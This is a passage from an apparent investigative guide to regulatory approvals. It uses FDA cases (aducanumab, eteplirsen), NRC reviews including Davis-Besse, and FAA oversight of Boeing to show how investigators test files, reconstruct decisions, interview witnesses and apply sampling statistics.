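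Anyone reusing these figures should be careful with the appendix, because its table of meetings adds up to 112, not 152, and lists eight meetings for aducanumab where the main text lists 13. The inspectors do not explain the difference. The 40 missing meetings may be the ones recorded as summaries, since there were about that many.

### The meetings missing from aducanumab's file

Biogen stopped both of its main aducanumab trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once the remaining data came in, one trial appeared to have succeeded and the other had not. In June 2019 FDA officials agreed to examine the results jointly with the company. Only five of the 13 meetings in the file took place between July 2019 and July 2020, when most of this joint work was done.

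*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, gives far higher counts, with more than 40 working-group meetings over those 12 months and at least 115 contacts in all. Committee staff asked both the FDA and Biogen for lists of contacts and supporting documents, then merged the two sets. Of the contacts, 66 were calls or email exchanges for which the only official trace was scheduling emails. Biogen kept the records of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, but officials did not file all of them in the agency's archive. The staff also found signs of at least four more meetings for which the FDA could produce no record, and the true total remains unknown.

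The file therefore accounted for at most about one in eight of that year's meetings, yet it would have looked fairly normal compared with its peers. It mentioned four meetings that had no minutes or summary. That is 31% if the 13 meetings include those four and 24% if they don't, compared with 24% for the whole sample. The number of meetings would not have made the file stand out either, since the appendix lists 15 for the cancer drug brigatinib, which raised no concern.

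Scoring a file against a checklist can identify incomplete records, but not a meeting that no document in the file mentions. Only evidence from outside the file exposed the gap in this case, on which the committees spent 18 months and read more than 500,000 pages. Nobody has investigated the other 23 drugs that way, and HHS OIG concedes that it cannot know whether their files also lack records of whole meetings.

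The file revealed more about disagreement. The FDA's biostatistics office opposed any approval. Ten of the 11 outside advisers who voted in November 2020 rejected the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA never asked those advisers about accelerated approval. Billy Dunn, the head of its neuroscience office, told them the agency was not using the drug's effect on amyloid, the protein in the brain plaques, as a surrogate for efficacy.

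The committees dated the change in approach to the following spring. An internal FDA council gave unfavourable feedback on traditional approval on April 7, 2021. Officials told Biogen on April 28 that they were considering accelerated approval, and they approved the drug on June 7. Accelerated approval had been on a list of options in June 2019, but the committees saw no sign that anyone had seriously considered it before April 2021. Their account suggests a late attempt to get the drug approved more than a plan that officials and the company had hidden from the advisers.

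Other documents show how close the FDA and Biogen had become. They wrote a joint briefing paper for the advisers, and FDA staff drafted a paragraph and asked Biogen to move it into the company's section. The FDA's statisticians, who had doubts about the data, received the draft paper two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review called the joint paper inappropriate, given the disagreement among staff. It judged the wider contacts appropriate, although they "exceeded the norm in some respects". *Congressional investigators say the FDA's controversial approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm* (Rutherford and Castronuovo, 2022) reported that, after the committees published their findings, the FDA said frequent contact with companies was its job and Biogen stood by the integrity of its actions.

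None of this proves undue pressure. Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run", and officials who want a drug to succeed may approve it without being pressured. Later evidence also gives some support to their reliance on amyloid. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid plaques, slowed the disease in a confirmatory trial and won traditional approval in 2023. Aducanumab's own benefit remains unconfirmed, because Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end its confirmatory trial. The reasons to question the approval are the unrecorded contacts and the sidelining of the statisticians.

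### Eteplirsen and the drugs that followed it

Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, first sought accelerated approval by trying to show that the drug helped boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy walk. The FDA found the trial data unreliable and steered the company towards a surrogate measure, the amount of the muscle protein dystrophin that patients produced. Reviewers then concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit. Outside advisers voted eight to five that the evidence was inadequate, and one of the eight later said he had pressed the wrong button.

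The director of the FDA's drug centre decided to approve it anyway, citing the data as a whole, the fatal nature of the disease and the lack of treatments. The director also argued that without approval the company would lack the money to keep researching this and similar drugs. An investigator should note that argument because it concerns the operator's finances, even though the director was worried about patients.

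The head of the office that led the review filed a formal dispute, the only internal one among the 24 drugs. According to memos in the file, the dispute also covered the centre director's conduct, including playing an unusually large role in the early review, planning and speaking at the advisers' meeting, and making it clear that the drug would be approved regardless of what the reviewers concluded. The FDA commissioner upheld the approval and found the director's involvement appropriate.

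The public knows about this quarrel because a senior official put it in writing, as officials are meant to do under the rule on administrative files. An office's files would look cleaner if dissenters kept quiet, so an investigator who finds no disagreement in any file from a busy office should ask the staff why.

Eteplirsen also shows that comparing approvals with one another can miss a departure from normal practice once later approvals have made it normal. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs, golodirsen, viltolarsen and casimersen, based on the same surrogate and similar effects, and it referred to eteplirsen's approval each time. It approved the first of them only after the company won an appeal. The clinical reviewer for another did not think the evidence clearly met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. The inspectors counted all three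 among the 21 drugs that raised no concern. To guard against this, an investigator can score later files against the legal standard and against files that predate the first departure.

### How much 14 clean files can rule out

The inspectors picked 10 drugs because of their reputations and drew 14 at random. All three outliers were among the 10. The inspectors had also modelled their questions on the complaints about aducanumab, so that drug was almost certain to fail. The comparison mostly confirmed that approvals with bad reputations had unusual files. Only the randomly drawn drugs can indicate how common such files are among other approvals.

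Fourteen files is a small sample for that purpose. If a share p of approvals has the problem, the chance that 14 randomly chosen files are all clean is (1 − p)¹⁴.

| True share of approvals with the problem | Chance that all 14 random files look clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 19% | 5% |

Statisticians usually set the ceiling at the problem rate that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time, which here is about 19%. Correcting for the fact that there were only 268 drugs to draw from hardly changes this, so up to 50 of them could have the same kind of problem. If a problem affected one approval in 20, the inspectors had only about an even chance of seeing it at all. They would have needed about 50 clean files to bring the ceiling down to 5%.

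The upper limit is higher for any one type of drug. Of the 14 randomly chosen drugs, seven treated cancer and seven treated other conditions, and finding no concerns in seven files is consistent with a rate of up to about 35%. The 19% figure also depends on the inspectors having classified every file correctly. Their appendix records that an advisory committee did not support mafenide acetate, a drug for bacterial infection approved in 1998, yet they counted it among the 21 without concerns and did not discuss it. The entry may be a mistake. If it is correct, and if mafenide was one of the random 14, an investigator could reasonably count one outlier in 14, which would raise the upper limit to about 30%.

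These ceilings only limit how much reassurance anyone can take from the clean files. With no outliers in 14, the most likely rate of unusual files among accelerated approvals is much lower than a fifth. An unusual file also doesn't establish that the approval was irregular, since most approvals with a suspicious gap may have an innocent explanation, as the earlier odds example showed.

### What the FDA agreed to change

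HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that Congress created in 2022, must advise on an application. It suggested requiring the council's advice when reviewers disagree, outside advisers raise serious concerns, or the application relies on analyses outside the original plan. It also recommended that the FDA make sure approval files properly document meetings with companies.

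The FDA rejected the first recommendation. It said that bringing in leaders from other parts of the agency would waste scarce resources, and that a council member who had advised on a drug might later be unable to decide an appeal over its withdrawal. It was willing to have the leaders of the responsible centre advise instead. The inspectors pointed out that only three of their 24 drugs would have needed the council, so the burden seemed small. But the FDA's alternative would not have helped much with eteplirsen, because the complaint was about the centre's own director.

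The agency agreed with the second recommendation but said it had already updated its procedures and needed to do nothing more. The inspector general closed both recommendations on May 18, 2026. The page for HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* lists the one on the council as unimplemented and the one on meeting records as implemented. Investigators who compare FDA files from before and after the update should therefore expect better minutes in the later ones.

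### Approvals just before a deadline

Even a thin record usually includes dates, so an investigator can compare timing across hundreds of approvals. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on most applications within a fixed period. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of these deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008).

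"Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months had more problems later. Compared with drugs approved at other times, they had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning (the FDA's most serious label warning), and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one form discontinued by the maker. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

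FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal. The researchers replied with a revised analysis and maintained that the association held. The original ratios are therefore a better guide to the direction of the association than to its exact size. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter and three other colleagues published in 2012, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Its data on advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

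Difficult applications may take longer and carry more risk, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the deadline did no harm. Comparing approvals made just before the deadline with those made just after it helps, because both groups took a long time. If only the group approved before the deadline has more safety problems, difficulty is a less convincing explanation.

It helps to compare the files' decision dates with their completeness scores. Decisions can be expected to cluster before a deadline, but the cluster deserves more attention if its files also have fewer minutes, fewer signed recommendations or more questions put off until after approval. Even then, the pattern would suggest haste, not necessarily pressure from the operator. The two are hard to separate at the FDA, because the industry that pays the fees also negotiates the review targets with the agency every few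 years.

### What faster reactor reviews can show

The same reasoning applies to nuclear power, where reviews sped up sharply in 2026. A commentary on Freedom Bunker, which defends the NRC's changes, reports that the agency approved construction of a BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months. This was four months ahead of schedule, and in earlier years the agency had estimated 36 months. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Senator Shelley Moore Capito said the NRC had also completed its fastest subsequent licence renewal, a further extension for a plant that has already had one, in nearly half the time and cost that had been normal two years before.

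The NRC charges applicants for its reviewers' hours, so a fall in cost suggests that staff did less work on the renewal, not just that they finished it sooner. Doing less work may be a real gain in efficiency. Capito and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credit leaner procedures that Congress ordered. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* includes a more modest explanation from another commissioner, Bradley Crowell. He said the agency could meet its targets partly because it was handling applications more or less one at a time, and he expected more difficulty once several arrived together.

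Reviewers may also have dropped questions they would once have pursued, and a review's speed alone cannot rule this out. The NRC has also lost staff, which leaves fewer people to ask those questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Crowell told senators those leaving were the most experienced staff. At the same hearing, Nieh promised "no rubber-stamping".

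The GAO did not find that safety reviews had suffered, but it considered it "too soon to assess" the effects of the changes. Most of the NRC officials and outside stakeholders it interviewed were unconcerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety or to review applications on time. Their confidence is some evidence, but half of the outside stakeholders had hired former NRC staff, and companies that want licences are unlikely to complain about getting them quickly. In a separate letter in June, GAO (2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations the GAO had made a year earlier. One area it singled out was whether the NRC had enough knowledgeable staff to review advanced reactors.

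An investigator can learn more by comparing what reviewers did in the time they had. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 gives figures on timeliness, inspection hours and staffing, which are a reasonable starting point. The approval files should show how many questions reviewers asked each applicant, on which topics, how many they withdrew without an answer, and which issues they postponed to a later licence. If reviewers covered the same topics in the same depth and spent less time waiting for replies, the agency probably became more efficient. If they asked no questions on a subject that had produced dozens in earlier reviews, the investigator would want to talk to the specialist responsible for it.

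Licence renewals are the better place to look for such differences, because many similar plants have gone through them. New reactor designs have few close comparisons, and one may need more questions on one subject and fewer on another for good engineering reasons. Comparisons will become harder because the new rule on reusing government test data will legitimately shorten some reviews. FedScoop reports that the NRC added a passage to the rule to confirm that safety standards stay the same, after critics warned they would be lowered. The approval file for a reactor that uses the rule should therefore contain the NRC's own evaluation of the reused data.

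### Inspections done from a desk

A file can also score well because someone completed every entry without doing the work it implies. The Transportation Department's inspector general found an example when auditing the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines, as reported in The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*. When FAA offices lacked the staff or travel money for a visit, inspectors sometimes inspected "virtually", although agency policy required them to postpone the inspection. Inspectors told the auditors that their front-line managers had instructed them to go ahead remotely.

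The auditors warned that a remote inspector may miss or misidentify a maintenance problem. They also found that inspectors could not fully evaluate safety trends because they lacked training in accessing and using United's data. The FAA agreed with most of the recommendations and promised to strengthen its inspection workforce. United said it had long supported giving the agency the resources it needs.

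Nothing in this account suggests that United asked for remote inspections. The instruction came from inside the FAA, and shortages of staff and money explain it. But a checklist would reveal a postponed inspection and not a virtual one, because a log that recorded only the date, the item and the result would look the same whether the inspector had stood beside the aircraft or watched a video call.

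Anyone who scores files for completeness should also test a few entries from each file, including files that look perfect. For an inspection, the tester would ask where the inspector was and what they examined, then look for a travel claim or photographs from that day. For a drug review, the tester would ask the statistician to produce the analysis behind a one-line conclusion. The tester should pick the entries at random, because officials who choose their own examples will choose good ones.

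## Rebuilding an undocumented decision from other evidence

An approval file may contain nothing about the days when officials made their decision. An investigator then has to reconstruct those days from calendars, emails, drafts, the operator's papers and people's memories. The NRC's November 2001 decision on the Davis-Besse plant is a useful example because the inspector general, the agency's chairman, a dissenting reviewer and the GAO wrote conflicting accounts of it.

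NRC staff were originally worried about cracking at Davis-Besse, not the corrosion that later made the plant notorious. In early 2001 another plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack like that could eventually break a nozzle off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting the reactor down. By mid-November only Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, was still resisting, because it wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then dropped it and let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

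### Securing the records and dating the decision

The investigator first stops records from disappearing, ideally before anyone hears that interviews are coming. This means asking the agency's computer staff to switch off automatic deletion and copy the mailboxes, shared folders and chat channels of everyone who worked on the approval. Asking employees to forward what they think is relevant is a poor substitute because they will leave things out, often innocently. The investigator should also write to the operator the same day, telling it to keep its own records. The investigator then works from copies, since opening a file can change the dates stored with it.

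The investigator next needs to identify the last point at which the decision could still have gone the other way, since nothing written afterwards can have influenced it. This point often comes before the approval is signed, because by then everyone knows the answer. Davis-Besse has three candidates on consecutive days: a telephone call to the company, a staff vote and the final decision by the director of the NRC's reactor office. The vote was a formality if managers had already made up their minds before the call.

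A timeline should note when each event happened and how the investigator knows about it. This one is based on the inspector general's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2001 | The director sends the draft order up the chain and calls operation past December without inspection "unacceptable" | Signed memo |
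| November 21 | The draft order goes to the commissioners; a separate memo notes that FirstEnergy's president has told the director about the cost of closing early | Both memos |
| November 27 | A senior manager telephones the president to ask what the company could offer to avoid the order; a list arrives that afternoon | Interviews |
| November 28 | FirstEnergy presents its offer in public; 12 to 16 NRC staff then meet for several hours and vote twice | Interviews only, for the staff meeting |
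| November 29 | The director speaks to three dissenters and drops the order | Interviews |
| November 30 | Staff explain the decision to the commissioners' assistants | Briefing materials |
| December 4 | The NRC accepts the offer and promises to send its reasons | Letter |
| Early December 2002 | The NRC sends its reasons | Letter with an eight-page enclosure |

The written evidence is thinnest for the three days in which the agency changed course. Staff could not give the inspector general any notes of the November 28 meeting or a list of who attended. Staff were supposed to document all important meetings under the NRC's own guidance, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), so someone should have recorded this one. The agency took a year to write down its reasons and called the delay an oversight.

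Drafts can fill some gaps in the record. An NRC index lists a series of emails about the shutdown order, which shrink from 25 pages in mid-October to 17 or 18 in early November. The later versions may be shorter only because of tidier formatting. An investigator would compare the versions line by line to see which safety arguments were removed, and find out who asked for the cuts. Modern software makes this easier because it records who made each edit and when.

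Each kind of electronic trace has weaknesses. A calendar entry shows only that people planned to meet. An access log might show that a manager first opened the risk assessment an hour after approving the plan, but it identifies the account, not the person using it, and she could have read a paper copy beforehand. Clocks on different systems may differ by minutes or by a time zone, so the investigator should check them against an event recorded in both systems.

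### Getting the operator's side

The operator usually has its own records of exchanges with the regulator, and it may have kept better notes. Combining the two sets of records revealed most of the meetings missing from aducanumab's file. At Davis-Besse, the president of FirstEnergy confirmed to the inspector general that he and the director had discussed the company's costs, which corroborates the NRC's memo of that conversation.

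An operator may withhold some documents by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An investigator can't demand the lawyer's note of an interview with an engineer, but can ask the engineer what happened at the meeting. A log of the withheld documents, with dates, authors and recipients, also helps. A cluster of emails in the log, sent to lawyers the night before a decision changed, would belong on the timeline even if nobody outside the company reads them.

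Legal privilege is less of an obstacle inside the regulator, because an inspector general can normally read the agency's legal advice. A senior NRC lawyer told the inspector general that his office had considered the shutdown order lawful. That mattered later, when other officials said they had doubted their legal position.

### Interviewing from the bottom up

Investigators should interview junior reviewers before interviewing those who signed the approval. The reviewers know which analyses existed and when they finished them, so investigators can more easily notice what a senior official leaves out. Because reviewers may fear for their jobs, they should be able to speak without their managers, or a lawyer who also represents their managers, in the room.

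The two votes on November 28 show why the exact question put to staff matters. Staff first voted on whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. An associate director then asked whether a nozzle was likely to break off, or another serious event to occur, before February 16, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The inspector general described this as unanimous agreement that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running.

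One of the three dissenters, a risk analyst named Steven Long, later objected to that description. In a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he said he had agreed only that a nozzle was unlikely to break off, as far as anyone knew. He did not accept that this meant there was no significant safety concern. He also recalled that managers outnumbered technical reviewers in the room, and that the first vote split, with managers against the order and reviewers in favour. He had thought the vote was a quick show of hands, after which someone would weigh the arguments.

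Long wrote 15 months after the meeting, when the decision was already notorious. Memory for conversations is poor even when the stakes are high. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared John Dean's testimony about his meetings with President Nixon to tapes of those meetings. Dean was right that Nixon knew about the Watergate cover-up but wrong about much of what each man had said. An investigator can therefore trust Long's memory of which side he was on more than his memory of anyone's exact words.

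The wording of a question can distort memories too. In a 1974 study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Viewers gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". "What happened after the public meeting?" is therefore a better opening than "When did the company start leaning on you?" The investigator should let the witness give a full account before showing them any documents, and should note which details the witness gave before seeing them.

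Witnesses may also have prepared together. Lawyers are entitled to prepare clients, and colleagues talk, but several people using the same unusual phrase may be repeating a shared script. Witnesses may also repeat an official explanation they have read. The GAO conducted its review from November 2002 to May 2004, mostly after the NRC had issued its written reasons, and some of its witnesses had probably read them. Senior officials can also make interviews hard to get. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded in 2020 that FAA leaders may have obstructed the transportation inspector general's review of the 737 MAX crashes. Investigators who meet resistance should report who refused to talk and when.

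The investigator should interview the signers last and show them whatever contradicts their account. The director told the inspector general that he had not been ready to issue the order on November 21 because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. Five days earlier, he had written in a memo that operation without inspections was unacceptable. He explained that he had sent the draft only to warn the commissioners that an order might be necessary. Nobody else the inspector general interviewed had doubted the legal basis, and the agency's chairman later wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts. He may have kept them to himself, or come to remember them after deciding not to act. An investigator shouldn't rely on his recollection unless something written at the time supports it.

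### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In political science, process tracing means testing explanations of a single event against the evidence each would have left. Stephen Van Evera named two of the most useful tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. A smoking gun test strongly confirms an explanation that passes and barely weakens one that fails.

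A hoop test can check the idea that officials dropped the Davis-Besse order because they feared a court fight. A senior official told the inspector general that litigation was very burdensome and that the agency liked to be sure of winning. If fear of litigation was the reason, the officials must have expected FirstEnergy to resist. But the company's president said he had told the director, shortly before the draft order reached the commissioners, that a telephone call would be enough to get the plant closed before December 31 if the staff remained unconvinced. The director confirmed that the company had offered to close without an order. The explanation therefore fails for the director, who made the decision, though colleagues who hadn't heard of the offer may have worried about a lawsuit.

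In an email to another manager, a senior NRC manager wrote that "we can justify today to shut these plants down" but that the agency was using its discretion. He thought it would be punitive to close a plant that would then sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment. The email is strong evidence that at least one manager thought the NRC could order a shutdown and preferred not to. It is weaker evidence about Davis-Besse itself, because he was writing about several plants and gave a practical reason as well as a financial one.

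The odds calculation used earlier for missing minutes shows why the two tests behave differently. Suppose again that operators pressure the signer in 10% of approvals. In a hoop test, the evidence might turn up in 95% of pressured approvals and 50% of ordinary ones. Finding it raises the chance of pressure only to 17%, while not finding it lowers the chance to about 1%. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence might turn up in 20% of pressured approvals and 1% of ordinary ones. Finding it raises the chance to 69%, while not finding it lowers the chance only to 8%. These figures are invented, and in a real case, failing to find the evidence counts this much only if the investigator searched where it would have been.

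The last step is to list what would have disproved each explanation. An investigator should start the list early and finish it before drafting any finding, because almost any email can seem to fit a favourite theory once it is on paper.

| Explanation for dropping the order | What would count heavily against it |
|---|---|
| Officials wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost | They did not know about the cost, or had already worked out that the delay was safe before they considered it |
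| FirstEnergy's safety measures made the delay acceptable | Staff accepted the measures without working out what they would achieve |
| Officials thought they needed proof of a leak | They had said at the time that strong suspicion was enough |

### Weighing the two accounts of Davis-Besse

The inspector general concluded that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had driven the delay "in large part". The company had told senior officials what an extra shutdown would cost. Staff openly said they had considered the cost, in line with an NRC goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners. The director said cost could count only if the plant remained safe. The inspector general still thought the delay defeated the purpose of asking vulnerable plants for prompt inspections.

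Nine days later the NRC's chairman replied for the whole Commission. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he called four of the five findings unjustified and accepted the other only in part. He wrote that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that none of its expert staff had seen a significant safety concern. He added that the request for inspections had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons earlier and made sure that they and the company understood the safety measures the same way.

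Much of the evidence fits both accounts. FirstEnergy would have had little reason to ask for a delay if closing early had cost nothing, so cost was bound to be a factor either way. The memo about the president's conversation shows that the director knew about the cost. The inspector general's explanation therefore passes a hoop test, but the memo doesn't confirm it. The draft order is also ambiguous because, as Meserve pointed out, the commissioners were told in its covering memo that staff would keep talking to the company.

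The corrosion isn't evidence of anyone's motive either. FirstEnergy didn't find the hole until March 7, 2002, three weeks after the shutdown, and Meserve fairly called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by it. But he used hindsight himself when he argued that the inspection had vindicated the staff because the cracks it found were within the range they had predicted.

Hindsight bias is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had learned how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than did people who hadn't, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had affected their judgment. An investigator can reduce this bias by giving independent engineers only the documents that existed on the day of the decision, with the plant's name removed, and asking what they would have done.

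The best evidence for deciding between the two accounts is what the staff learned between November 21 and November 29. According to Meserve, FirstEnergy's offer made the delay acceptable. The company promised, among other things, to shut the plant down six weeks earlier than planned, lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand. The inspector general found no analysis from that autumn of how much these steps would reduce the risk. Some staff said it was intuitive that the earlier date and lower temperature would help, while others doubted they would help much. One official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing".

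Staff thought the control room operator would make a real difference. After accepting the offer, they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties. Meserve said the misunderstanding was soon resolved and had not affected the risk assessment. The inspector general found no sign that anyone redid the risk analysis afterwards. The misunderstanding is the strongest evidence against Meserve's account, because people who based a safety judgment on a measure would normally make sure they knew what it was.

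The briefing on November 30 is the best evidence in his favour. It shows that staff already had a technical argument the day after the decision, so they did not invent one a year later for the inspector general. But staff also told the commissioners' assistants that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles they were using. The remaining principle was that the risk of damage to the reactor core should rise very little.

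Even that was doubtful on the NRC's own figures. The agency put the chance of a broken nozzle causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at 1 in 370. Together, these give a core damage risk of 1 in 18,500 per year, and NRC guidance would normally rule out a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000. The NRC calculated a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage from the seven-week delay, ten times the ceiling in its guidance on relaxing a plant's technical rules. Officials told the GAO that the delay was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed using this figure, although it appears in the reasons they sent to FirstEnergy.

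Long also objected that the staff had calculated the risk only for the 47 days after December 31, although the same danger had existed for the 150 days since the NRC first asked for inspections. He argued that waiting until December 31 would already have been too long by the test the staff used to justify the extra 47 days.

Long blamed the managers' reasoning rather than the company's finances. He thought they had relied on an unreliable risk model and had wrongly believed they needed proof of a leak at Davis-Besse itself, even though all six similar plants had already found leaks. Many staff members told the inspector general they believed this proof was needed too. Officials who honestly believed this could have dropped the order without caring about FirstEnergy's costs, but the belief is hard to reconcile with the draft order, which had relied on strong suspicion alone.

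The evidence makes it more likely than not that concern for the owner's costs led officials to look for an alternative to the order, but it does not establish that this concern also led them to lower their safety standard. GAO investigators read internal emails, notes and briefing slides, and found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the agency's denial that cost had driven the decision. The NRC had documented so little of the decision that the investigators also couldn't judge whether it was reasonable.

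These accounts also don't show that FirstEnergy put undue pressure on anyone by citing its costs. It argued openly and offered to shut the plant down if the NRC insisted. The clearest evidence of improper influence came from a criminal investigation. In January 2006 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $28 million, and FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. The inspector general had left the accuracy of the company's information to other investigators. Investigators who look only for threats and favours can miss an operator that wins approval by misleading reviewers.

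### Following a dissent through the 737 MAX engine review

Reconstruction is easier when somebody objected in writing, because the investigator can split the objection into separate points and look for the decision-maker's answer to each. In April 2026 the US transportation department's inspector general reported on such a case, a dispute inside the FAA about the engines of Boeing's 737 MAX.

The engines have a load reduction device that limits vibration if an event such as a bird strike unbalances the engine. When the device activates, it can also release more than a quart of oil into the aircraft's air supply. This happened on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. On the second, near New Orleans, the pilot had trouble seeing past the first officer, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. Both aircraft landed safely.

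The FAA's accident investigators wanted immediate changes. FlightGlobal reports that in October 2024 they warned that smoke could cut visibility in the cockpit to five inches within 30 seconds. They recommended taking off with at least the left engine's air supply to the cabin switched off. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Faces Another 737 MAX Audit* explains that the FAA's certification staff disagreed, arguing that new take-off procedures could add to pilots' workload and create other hazards. According to Reuters, a review board with the final say met in November and decided against immediate action, leaving the matter to the FAA's standard process.

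*FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, a report by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the board had complied with policy but had not addressed every safety concern the investigators raised. The report's full title adds that further assessment is warranted. A reviewer using a checklist based only on the policy would have found no fault with the board's decision.

The dissent contained at least two kinds of objection. One was about take-off procedures, and the FAA had a substantive answer, which was the extra workload for pilots. The other was about the FAA's method of assessing risk, which the investigators thought relied too much on human judgment and might not be cautious enough. The FAA can't answer that complaint with a favourable risk assessment, because the investigators were disputing how it produced such assessments. Answering it would require defending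 the method or trying a more cautious one to see whether the result changed.

Outside evidence gives the investigators some support. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board issued urgent recommendations on the same hazard in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. The board was concerned that smoke could enter the aircraft and that pilots might not know what to do. The recommendations do not settle whether the proposed take-off procedure was a good idea. The auditors noted no further reports of the device activating as of January 2026, which is reassuring but is little evidence of how dangerous the next activation would be.

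The published findings do not show that Boeing influenced the board, but the order of events raises some questions. In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that the second incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then changed its mind three days later. In July it agreed with the FAA on a timetable of more than three years for a permanent fix. The board met four months after the FAA had accepted that slow schedule. An investigator would want Boeing's and the FAA's copies of the messages from those three days, and would ask the board's members whether they had felt free to reopen the July agreement. The accident investigators could say which of their concerns they still considered unanswered.

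## Testing whether the people who signed were pressured

A good timeline might show that the operator called a reviewer on Wednesday and she withdrew her objection on Thursday. She may have heard a convincing argument or feared for her job. To find out which, an investigator has to ask her in a way that makes it safe to answer, then check her account against personnel records and how managers assigned work.

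The best-documented example is Boeing's delegated approval unit, whose members inspect aircraft and sign certificates for the FAA. Since 2016, Boeing, the FAA and a panel of outside experts have asked them about pressure.

### What 32 interviews can establish

In 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its own review found that about a third of the unit's members worried about interference from the rest of the company and about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior Boeing officials later dismissed those worries in interviews with congressional staff, according to Stars and Stripes. In February 2021 the FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million to resolve allegations that managers had interfered with members working on the 787.

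The FAA then interviewed 32 Boeing staff between May and July 2021, and 35% of them voiced concerns about the unit's independence. One described a culture in which members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp". That August, an FAA manager wrote to Boeing that the way the company appointed and managed members gave it ample opportunity to interfere. Boeing said it had begun an internal review and reminded managers to respect the unit's independence. It also supported the FAA's plan to survey all 1,400 members anonymously.

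No whole number of people is exactly 35% of 32, but 11 is the closest. If 11 of 32 randomly chosen members report a problem, the share in the whole unit could differ a good deal from 34%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. With p = 11/32 and n = 32, the interval runs from about 20% to 52%, or roughly 290 to 720 of the 1,400 members. Even the bottom of that range would be a serious problem, so 32 interviews were enough to justify a larger inquiry. They were far too few to tell whether matters had improved since 2016. With 400 interviews and the same share, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 39%.

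The formula assumes that the FAA chose the 32 at random. If managers had suggested the names, or if only people with a grievance had volunteered, the true figure could easily lie outside the interval. A member may also be concerned about independence because of the unit's structure, even if nobody has ever pressured them. An investigator learns more by asking whether, in the past year, anyone wanted the member to sign for something the member thought was noncompliant, and what happened next.

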